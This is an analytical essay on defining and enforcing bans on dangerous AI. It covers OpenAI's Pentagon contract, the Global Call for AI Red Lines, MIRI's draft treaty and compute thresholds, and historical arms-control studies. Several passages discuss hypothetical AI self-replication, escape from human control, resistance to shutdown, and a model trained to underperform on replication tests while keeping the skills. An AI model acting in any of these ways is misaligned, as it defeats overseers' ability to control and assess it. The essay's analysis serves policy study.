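| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | Consistent with applicable law, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons" |

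A contract that permits "all lawful" uses forbids only what the law already forbids, though it may give the company an extra remedy, such as ending the contract after a breach. Its limits change whenever the law changes, and the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what the law means.

The autonomous weapons clause in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon applies only where some other rule requires human control. The main rule that might do so is Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each target. A weapon that passed the directive's review could therefore use OpenAI's software to select its own targets without clearly breaking the contract. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes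 would not loosen it. The contract cites the directive by its 2023 date, which supports this reading, but it gives no date for "Department policy".

The word "intentionally" makes the ban on surveillance depend on the user's purpose. An analyst might ask the system to trace a foreign suspect's contacts and receive detailed profiles of hundreds of Americans. Because the analyst did not set out to watch them, the Pentagon could say that it had kept to the contract. Anthropic had warned in emails to the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The qualifier does address a real problem, since any intelligence agency will sometimes collect Americans' data by accident, and a contract that every accident breached would be unworkable. A duty to delete and report such data would have allowed for accidents without excusing their results.

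The March amendment did close one gap. It states that the ban covers deliberate tracking of Americans through personal data that the government buys from companies, a practice that American law restricts much less than wiretapping. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a further change to the contract. The new wording addresses bought data more explicitly than Anthropic's phrase "mass surveillance", which does not specify how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass".

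OpenAI may also be better placed to notice a breach. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. These arrangements could reveal uses that Anthropic had no way to see. But if OpenAI's staff object to a use that the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful, the contract's general rule favours the Pentagon.

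## Proposals to prohibit dangerous AI capabilities

AI companies' contracts and usage policies limit what particular customers may do with a model. Some scientists, campaigners and former heads of state want international bans that would apply to everyone and cover what AI systems can do as well as how people use them. Many of the systems they worry about don't exist yet, so drafters can't define the bans by pointing to existing examples.

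### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and development

A ban on AI can forbid any of four things:

- A use is something people do with a system. The EU's ban on live facial recognition by police, in Article 5 of the AI Act, is of this kind.
- A behaviour is something a system does, such as copying itself to another computer without permission.
- A capability is something a system could do, whether or not it ever has.
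- Development is the work of building a system, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation.

When a violation can be detected depends on what the ban prohibits. Investigators can prove a prohibited use or behaviour from logs and witnesses, but only after it has happened. Inspectors can see development under way, because training a large model takes thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. A capability exists once training produces it, but nobody may know until someone runs the right test.

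### Why a capability is harder to define than a device

Arms inspectors can usually measure what a treaty bans. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. The paper argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harm in advance. Researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

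Evaluators infer a capability by giving a model a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have prompted it badly or stopped too soon.

The result of a capability test also depends on the conditions under which the model is tested. A model that fails at a task in a chat window may succeed when it can run code, search the web and check its own work. Its abilities can also grow after release, as users find better prompts and build better tools around it. A ban on a capability would have to specify the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill, or leave those choices to the evaluators.

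Unlike a landmine, which somebody has to design, an AI capability can also appear without anyone planning it. Developers train a model on a huge range of text and code, then find out what it has learned. A company might discover that it had broken a ban only after building the forbidden system.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Its launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. One signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, used to run the OPCW, the inspectorate for chemical weapons.

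The call itself asks for "clear and verifiable red lines" without saying what they are. The campaign's website offers examples but endorses none of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some of the examples concern uses, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what the campaign calls behaviours:

- deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction"
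- developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization"
- developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated" if people lose meaningful control of them

The campaign defines behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", so its bans on behaviours are really bans on capabilities. If a company's model could copy itself without permission but never has, the company would comply with a ban on the behaviour of replication, but may have to withdraw the model under a ban on the capability.

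Critics object that most of the examples name a subject for regulation without saying where the line falls. For instance, models keep getting better at the tasks involved in copying themselves, and no level of ability stands out as the place to stop. A "red line" against AI that threatens many jobs or spreads inaccurate claims could take the same form and would be just as unclear.

The critics also think AI developers and users have already crossed some of the lines. Governments use AI for mass surveillance, and many chatbots pass for people. The line on weapons of mass destruction depends on how much help counts as "facilitating". According to the campaign's own website, leading companies rate their newest models' potential for biological misuse as medium to high. A strict reader could conclude that those models already cross the line.

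One of the organisers replied that the call was only a first step, and that a threshold can be set even where no natural one exists. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants pick an acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000. That figure could have been ten times higher or lower, but it still gives the industry a limit to meet. A treaty could state the principle and let a technical body set and update the numbers.

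This is a good answer to the complaint that any threshold would be arbitrary. But aviation regulators can estimate the chance of a crash from decades of accidents and engineering tests, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

The organisers have since made at least one example more specific. The original line on cyberattacks covered the uncontrolled release of agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". By mid-2026 they had added three things that the line covers at a minimum, including fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure and the discovery of software flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

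Critics also expect disagreement when governments begin negotiating, because supporters may have signed with different prohibitions in mind. Many governments that had endorsed the principles of the Geneva Protocol similarly would not support a definition that covered tear gas and herbicides.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

A month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling only for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed the statement within weeks.

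Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the statement's introduction, which describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This would be easy to dispute as a legal definition. A company could point to a few tasks at which people still beat its system, or argue that the system's lead was not significant. The statement would also ban development, so regulators would have to recognise superintelligence before it was finished. It also doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus.

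These gaps are less serious in a petition than they would be in a statute. According to its introduction, the statement is meant to publicise how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In the organisers' polling, 64 percent of respondents agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. These results suggest that a simple demand can win broad support, but respondents did not have to agree on where to draw the line.

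### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

Some researchers have written out a complete ban. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on developing any AI system above an agreed amount of computation. The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods.

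The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not apply this definition alone, so the draft adds a presumption that any developer who breaks the treaty's limits on training without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. The developer can't rebut this by arguing that its model is harmless.

The limits count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

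| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site and in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs that are already routine. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They set a lower limit for existing models because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Governments can't recall the many that are free to download, but they might stop people from improving them much.

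The drafters anticipated several ways to get around the treaty. They defined AI broadly, because a treaty that covered only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent something that technically wasn't machine learning. They admit that the definition may be too broad. They also found no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so the treaty's limit applies to a cluster's total computing power. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, and governments could not split clusters up to escape the rule. Above 10²² operations, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. A new method would therefore be forbidden until someone approved it, much as the general purpose criterion forbids a new poison as soon as it is invented.

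The definitions set limits for each training run but don't specify whether several runs on the same model count together. A developer might improve a model through many small runs that don't need approval. The treaty's general duty not to advance towards superintelligence might cover this, but the developer could reply that every run was within the limits.

The exceptions are open-ended too. The treaty's technical body may allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" by its director. A company could stretch the medical exception by training a general model and describing it as a medical one. The main check is that the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. This should work while they distrust each other, but not if both want the same exception.

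Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a technology in advance. They consider its wording too weak for their purpose, because it would not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty they propose.

### Why a ban on an outcome comes too late

Hernández (2025) argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that rules such as "No AI that could escape human control", which describe what many supporters of a ban fear, fail as law because a ban has to apply before the harm happens. If a rule forbids whatever leads to human extinction, officials can't be sure that a system qualifies until it is too late to enforce the rule. Before then, a developer can insist that its system is safe.

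Hernández, a lawyer, accepts that courts handle vague definitions all the time. When a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the mistake is tragic but society survives it. She also worries that an AI ban would rely on fines, as the EU does, and that companies could treat these as a cost of doing business while their lawyers looked for grey areas.

The argument goes slightly too far. A ban on AI that "could" escape control uses an effect test, and regulators apply such tests in advance when they refuse to certify an aircraft that could break up in flight. But they have no reliable way to find out whether a particular AI system could escape control.

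Hernández proposes banning precursors, the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, such as an AI's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or systematically deceive people. Developers would be liable for crossing a line whether or not they meant to. She compares these lines to figures used in nuclear arms control, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. But inspectors use that figure as the rough amount from which somebody could make a bomb. It doesn't define a nuclear weapon, and a state can't lawfully build one with 7 kilograms. The better lesson from nuclear control may be to combine a broad ban with a number that inspectors can use to decide when to worry.

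A second alternative is to require safeguards. The Global Call's line against systems that people can't shut down in effect requires an off switch. The EU's new ban on "nudification" systems similarly lets companies sell a capable image generator if its protections are adequate. Inspectors can test a safeguard more easily than they can predict a catastrophe, but somebody has to decide how often the safeguard may fail.

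Licensing is a third option. Developers would need permission before they trained or released a model, and would have to persuade a regulator that it was safe. The middle band of the draft treaty is a licensing system, with inspectors who examine the code and data and can order a pause. A regulator can respond to evasions that the drafters did not foresee. But licensing replaces the bright line with the regulator's judgment, so much depends on how well the regulator resists pressure from companies and governments.

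A regulator can also enforce the spirit of a ban. Japan's tax authority reportedly penalises companies that follow the letter of the law but defeat its purpose, and it publishes answers to companies' questions so they know roughly what to expect. Hernández doubted that this would work for AI, because companies could move their most dangerous projects to countries where officials read the rules more literally. A treaty with nearly universal membership would reduce that problem, whichever approach it took.

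### Computation thresholds in law

Lawmakers have so far mostly used the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

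The difference between these numbers is easier to see as time. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A data centre with 10,000 of them would therefore reach the two thresholds as follows:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations per second

EU: 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

California: 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

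With only 16 chips, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, a developer would need two years to reach even 10²⁴.

Neither law bans models above its threshold, so a badly placed threshold does limited harm. The developer of a harmless model above it has to do some paperwork. In the EU, the Commission can also put a smaller model in the same category as those above the threshold if it is capable enough. A ban that relied on the threshold alone would not cover dangerous models below it.

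The case for counting operations is that a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many it will take. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability, but they point out that before training a model, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s.

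### How computation loses track of capability

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, it falls to about a tenth in two years. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model that only just crossed California's in 2026 could be matched in 2028 by one that only just crossed the EU's.

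The same trend would undermine the limit on unmonitored chips. If 16 chips need two years to train a certain model today, the same chips will need less than three months to train an equally capable one after two years of progress. Governments could lower the limits every year to compensate, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

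Developers can also stay below a computation threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computation, so a threshold may cover the large model but miss the small one. To address this, the AI Act's recitals count the computation a developer uses to generate training data. They don't clearly count the much larger amount used to train the model that produced the data, especially if another company trained it.

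A threshold based on training doesn't capture what people gain by using more computation at run time. Since OpenAI released its o-series of models, developers have improved results by letting models reason for longer before they answer. Users can also run many copies at once. Neither changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so neither counts as training. Under the draft treaty, someone could also build better prompts and tools around an existing model without starting a training run. Scher and colleagues concede that if a model could already cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well, with more invasive measures. They see this as a reason to stop before models reach that point.

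The proposed treaty would ban some research to prevent better algorithms from undermining its limit on computation. The proposal calls such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea" but says that no limit on computation would last without it. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But "research that advances toward superintelligence" is much harder to define than a number of operations, so the treaty would depend on the kind of judgement that a numerical limit was supposed to avoid.

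Hernández expects companies to game computation limits and prefers capability tests. Companies could also game tests, and a model can't be tested until it has been at least partly trained. The choice between limits and tests depends largely on whether evaluators improve their tests faster than developers improve their algorithms.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

The leading AI companies already have capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, they promised to set out the levels at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contain such levels. Most trigger extra safeguards, but OpenAI's highest level requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

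The company that wrote the policy also decides whether its model has reached a threshold. Outsiders can sometimes check the reasoning. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the part of its February 2026 risk report about automating AI research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the survey revealed little about the risk because it had too few participants and poorly framed questions. METR could publish this criticism but had no power to change the decision.

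Companies can also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In 2025 the policy set one threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The current policy sets it at a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is a much higher bar. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the policy also separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. OpenAI's 2025 policy revision lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

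Companies can reasonably defend these changes. They wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew how the models would develop, and a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision corrects a badly set threshold or weakens a commitment, especially when a company raises a threshold as its models approach it.

### Anthropic meets a threshold by expectation

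On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public, that it had met one of its thresholds, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. A company meets this threshold when its models improve as much in one year as they normally would in two, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

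The policy applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" such a doubling. Zinner reports that the filing based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what the company had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety report is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

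Zinner traced how the filing changed over two weeks. In the version of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third version, it said it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can face lawsuits if they leave a serious risk out of such a filing, which may be why the news appeared there first.

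The word "expect" partly solves Hernández's problem, because a rule that required evidence of faster progress would always lag behind the work it was supposed to govern. By the time a new model scores higher on a test, the research behind it is finished.

However, relying on expectations makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted version that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. They had data to argue about, but the November decision rests on forecasts, and Anthropic has not published enough of them for outsiders to judge it.

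Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Under its policy, the company plans to improve security, study its models' goals more closely, and set up a system that records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. These precautions may be sensible, but the threshold serves as a warning rather than a prohibition.

### Five ways to write "no autonomous self-replication"

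The Global Call's line against self-replication shows how much depends on the form of a definition. Suppose the drafters want to prevent an AI system from copying itself onto computers outside its operators' control and continuing to run there without anyone's approval. They could write the ban in five ways:

| Type of definition | Possible wording | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| List | Nobody may release the models named in the annex | New models, and altered versions of the named ones |
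| Design test | No system designed to copy itself without authorisation | Systems that learned to do so from general training |
| Purpose test | Nobody may build or run a system in order to make it replicate | Accidents, and developers who hide their aims |
| Effect test | No system that can copy itself without authorisation | Systems whose ability the tests failed to reveal |
| Threshold test | No system that completes more than half of a standard set of replication tasks | Systems just below the line, and methods the tasks don't cover |

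The design and purpose tests would cover someone who deliberately built a self-spreading program. They are poorly suited to the larger worry, which is that a system might replicate even though no person designed or wanted it to. The purpose test worked for chemical weapons because a nerve agent has no purposes of its own and somebody has to decide to use it.

The effect test is closest to what the drafters want to prevent, but it would also cover a lot of useful software. A model that can write programs and rent servers for its user may have most of the skills needed to copy itself, so a ban on the ability may also ban the best programming assistants. A ban on only the act would not apply until a copy was already running elsewhere. With a threshold on standard tasks, developers would know whether a model was banned, but they could train it to do badly on those tasks while it kept the underlying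 skills.

The design and effect tests also depend on what counts as permission. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a budget and a general instruction to rent whatever computers it needs. If the agent starts a copy of itself on a rented server, the company could claim it had authorised the copy in advance. Drafters could prevent this by requiring a named person to approve each new copy, but cloud services that automatically start extra copies when demand rises would then need an exception.

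## Comparative studies of why weapon bans hold or fail

The history of one ban rarely shows how much its wording mattered. The protocol on blinding lasers may have lasted because its drafters closed a gap, or because armies had little use for the weapon. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by comparing many bans.

### What Scharre and Lamberth found

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) surveys attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the New START nuclear treaty. Its summary table has 44 entries, including outright bans, limits on numbers and exports, and a few unwritten understandings between enemies.

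They count an attempt as successful if it restrained how states developed, produced, deployed or used a weapon, and they treat success as a matter of degree. Only six entries are outright failures: the medieval popes' ban on crossbows, the 1899 declaration on gas shells, a 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities, two efforts to control submarines, and the 1980 rules on landmines.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre and Lamberth argue that the most important factor in whether a ban holds is the weapon's military value, which states weigh against how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon does the same job. Gas also has real military value, because it forces an enemy to fight in masks, but most armies have given it up, partly because they fear retaliation in kind.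 Scharre and Lamberth cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

They also call clarity essential, because enemies who can hardly talk to each other need a simple rule that both can recognise, such as "no gas". In the survey, complete bans mostly did better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. One such rule required a submarine to surface, give a warning and take the crew on board before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to obey it in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities. Then German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. Both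 rules failed without anyone redefining a word, the first because obeying it was too dangerous for submarine crews and the second because of one accident.

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions complicate the argument that bans should be simple. Both open with a promise never to use the weapon "under any circumstances", but their definitions contain detailed exceptions. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters did this deliberately, to get the stigma of a total ban while letting some governments keep weapons they already owned. They expect detailed exceptions to work only for existing weapons, because nobody can predict the technical details of new ones. For new weapons, they recommend a ban based on what a weapon is intended to do. They cite the laser protocol as an example, although its text strictly refers to what a weapon is designed to do.

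They argue that states need some way to see whether others are complying, but not necessarily inspectors. The naval treaties of the 1920s had no inspectors, perhaps because other states could see battleships being built. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made almost no difference.

The evidence that a ban's clarity affects whether it holds is weaker than the evidence that the weapon's military value does. The complete bans mostly covered weapons that militaries could do without, while the partial rules covered submarines and aircraft, which they needed. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on submarines and aircraft might have worked, but their table is evidence against this. It shows that governments discussed banning submarines in 1899 and again in 1921–22, and neither ban came into force.

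### Who checks compliance with 128 treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used it in April 2026 to sort 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by how anyone checks compliance:

- verified: an independent body has access and can confirm what states report
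- demonstrated: states report on themselves and nobody checks
- consultation: states can raise concerns, but nothing binding follows
- none

They found that the largest group of treaties, nearly 40 percent, has no oversight at all. They also found that states almost stopped creating verified agreements, with 17 concluded in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

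Tefera and colleagues conclude that verification requires trust between states that feel vulnerable to each other. Their counts show when states agreed to verification but not why, so they can't test this conclusion. The analysis also doesn't cover how precisely each treaty defines the weapon or whether its members obeyed, so it can't show whether verified treaties work better. Scharre and Lamberth's table lists the laser protocol, which has no inspectors, as a success.

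The work was also done quickly, at a two-day event that was open to students as well as researchers and asked small teams for something like a blog post (Alva Myrdal Centre, *Research Sprint*, 2026). Some of the classifications look doubtful. Tefera and colleagues list the SALT agreements of the 1970s as an achievement of independent inspection, but under those agreements the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other with their own satellites. Another team at the event assessed verification in more detail, scoring the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic, but it covered only 31 agreements (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

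### Is the laser ban a model for autonomous weapons?

In 2015 campaigners and a legal scholar disagreed about what the protocol banning blinding lasers proved. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* argued that governments could ban autonomous weapons in advance because they had done so with blinding lasers. It found the same five concerns in both debates: offence to the public conscience, danger to civilians, the spread of the weapons, doubts about existing law, and the need to protect legitimate technology.

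Two of these parallels are fairly persuasive. Governments worried in 1995 that a ban on blinding lasers would hold back useful ones, but armies kept improving laser-guided weapons and eye surgeons came to use lasers routinely. The second parallel is the risk that the weapon would spread. The ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and autonomous weapons could become just as cheap. A report on one of the ICRC's expert meetings estimated that rich countries would keep their lead in blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says the risk of spread helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

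Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the laser ban had succeeded because states gave up so little. They could still use lasers to aim weapons, and a dazzler could often achieve the same result as a blinding laser. She combined her own study of past bans with a similar one by Sean Watts to identify twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only one, a clear and narrow scope, concerns the ban's wording.

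| A ban is more likely to succeed if | Crootof's view of autonomous weapons in 2015 |
|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | They are very effective |
| Armies have other ways to do the same job | Not where a person would die or react too slowly |
| The weapon is familiar and well understood | No other weapon acts so independently |
| Earlier rules cover it or something similar | There are none |
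| It is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | They could be very disruptive |
| Armed forces have not yet adopted it | Some already have |
| It causes needless suffering | It need not |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | Armies can use it with discrimination |
| It is notorious enough to provoke a campaign | Yes |
| States are committed to new rules | Most states developing the weapons are uninterested or opposed |
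| The ban has a clear and narrow scope | Nobody agrees on what it would cover |
| Others can identify violations | This would be extremely difficult |

Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this objection. It conceded that blinding lasers would not have changed warfare much, while autonomous weapons might transform it, and concluded that banning autonomous weapons was even more urgent. Crootof answered that this did not address whether states would give up such weapons voluntarily. She is right, because the more a weapon would change war, the more armies will want it.

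But some of the twelve conditions can change, and campaigners can help change them. The United States, for instance, dropped its opposition to a laser protocol after Human Rights Watch exposed its weapons programmes. Crootof also thought states might regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not ban them, and she supported Human Rights Watch's proposal for a group of government experts on the subject.

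In September 2026, such a group agreed on a definition that partly meets the condition on scope, but this did not make the United States or Russia want binding rules.

Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, later questioned the comparison itself. She noted that the law judges weapons by their design and capabilities but soldiers by their behaviour. Supporters of a ban treat autonomous systems as weapons when they argue that governments can ban them, and as soldiers when they argue that the machines could not obey the law of war. Opponents also switch between the two, and Crootof admits to having done so herself. An autonomous system might also be software or a network of sensors and robots, in which case a precedent about a single portable device helps little.

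### The cost of letting inspectors in

If states need to see whether others are complying, it seems odd that they so rarely allow inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states. State B could arm in secret, and state A wants to stop it. If B stays closed to inspectors, A has only its own spies and satellites. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, a deal can then hold only if

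[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that B's secret programme succeeds in a given period, at which point everyone can see it
- τ is the chance that A detects a programme that has not yet succeeded
- S is the total value of having a deal rather than an arms race or war, and so the most A can offer B for complying
- G is what B gains if the programme succeeds, compared with being caught and punished
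- k is what the programme costs B

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the left side is 1 + 9τ and the right side is 5 − 1 = 4, so the deal holds if A has at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the programme.

Inspections help state A check whether state B is complying, but inspectors at a military base may also learn how to attack it. That knowledge would improve A's prospects in a war and give A a reason to break the deal. Sometimes no level of access is enough to reassure A without endangering B.

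Coe and Vaynman found this problem, that inspections can expose a state's weaknesses to its rivals, in three periods that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to keep Germany weak, while Britain resisted them because they would reveal its own weaknesses. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

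### When the civilian version looks the same

The problem gets worse when a banned weapon looks like something legal. Even if A watches B's factory all day, it may not learn whether B is cheating, so τ falls no matter how good A's satellites are. A may also wrongly accuse B, which the model rules out.

Battleships were easy to limit in the 1920s because merchant ships didn't have heavy armour and large guns. Ballistic missiles were harder to limit because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets were larger and stood on open pads. The two could now be told apart, so the superpowers could limit missiles without inspectors.

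The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to ban weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks that began in 1978, the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a banned weapon. The United States said it would never use the shuttle that way but struggled to prove it.

Different wording would not have solved this. Under a design test or a purpose test, the owner can say the spacecraft is for repairs. An effect test also covers repair craft, so governments that want repairs will demand an exception, which a cheat can then use. A list can name known weapons but leaves the repair craft legal.

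Nuclear technology has the same problem, since one plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But governments can accept inspectors at an enrichment plant more easily, because they learn little there about the country's tanks and aircraft. AI inspections would reveal more, because armies and companies use AI for so many purposes. Lamberth and Scharre add that an autonomous weapon can look identical to an ordinary one, and that its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave.

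One proposal is to ban something visible when the actual concern is hard to observe. States worried about swarms of autonomous drones could prohibit all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles, although the concern was the nuclear warheads some of them carried. Compliance with such a deliberately broad ban is much easier to check, but armies have to give up weapons that nobody was worried about, which makes them less likely to agree.

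### Do states ban only what they don't want?

States may write tight bans mainly for weapons they don't want. If so, researchers will find that tightly worded bans hold, even if the wording contributes nothing. The laser protocol fits this explanation, since the American military saw no need for blinding lasers. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Many states have renounced chemical weapons, so this goes too far, but it is a fair warning against treating compliance as proof of good drafting.

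The same problem affects comparisons between members and non-members. Members of the cluster munitions convention seem to have obeyed its ban on use, but many of the states that expected to need the weapon never joined. A database of treaties also leaves out every weapon that governments failed to agree on. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this by studying failed negotiations as well as successful ones.

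There are also too few cases to isolate the effect of any one of the twelve conditions, and researchers disagree about how to classify the cases. Scharre and Lamberth's table lists the cluster munitions convention as generally successful, but their text calls it less successful than the landmine treaty. The table also counts the Hague rule against poison as a success and the Hague declaration on gas shells as a failure, though a researcher who considers gas a poison would have to count both as failures.

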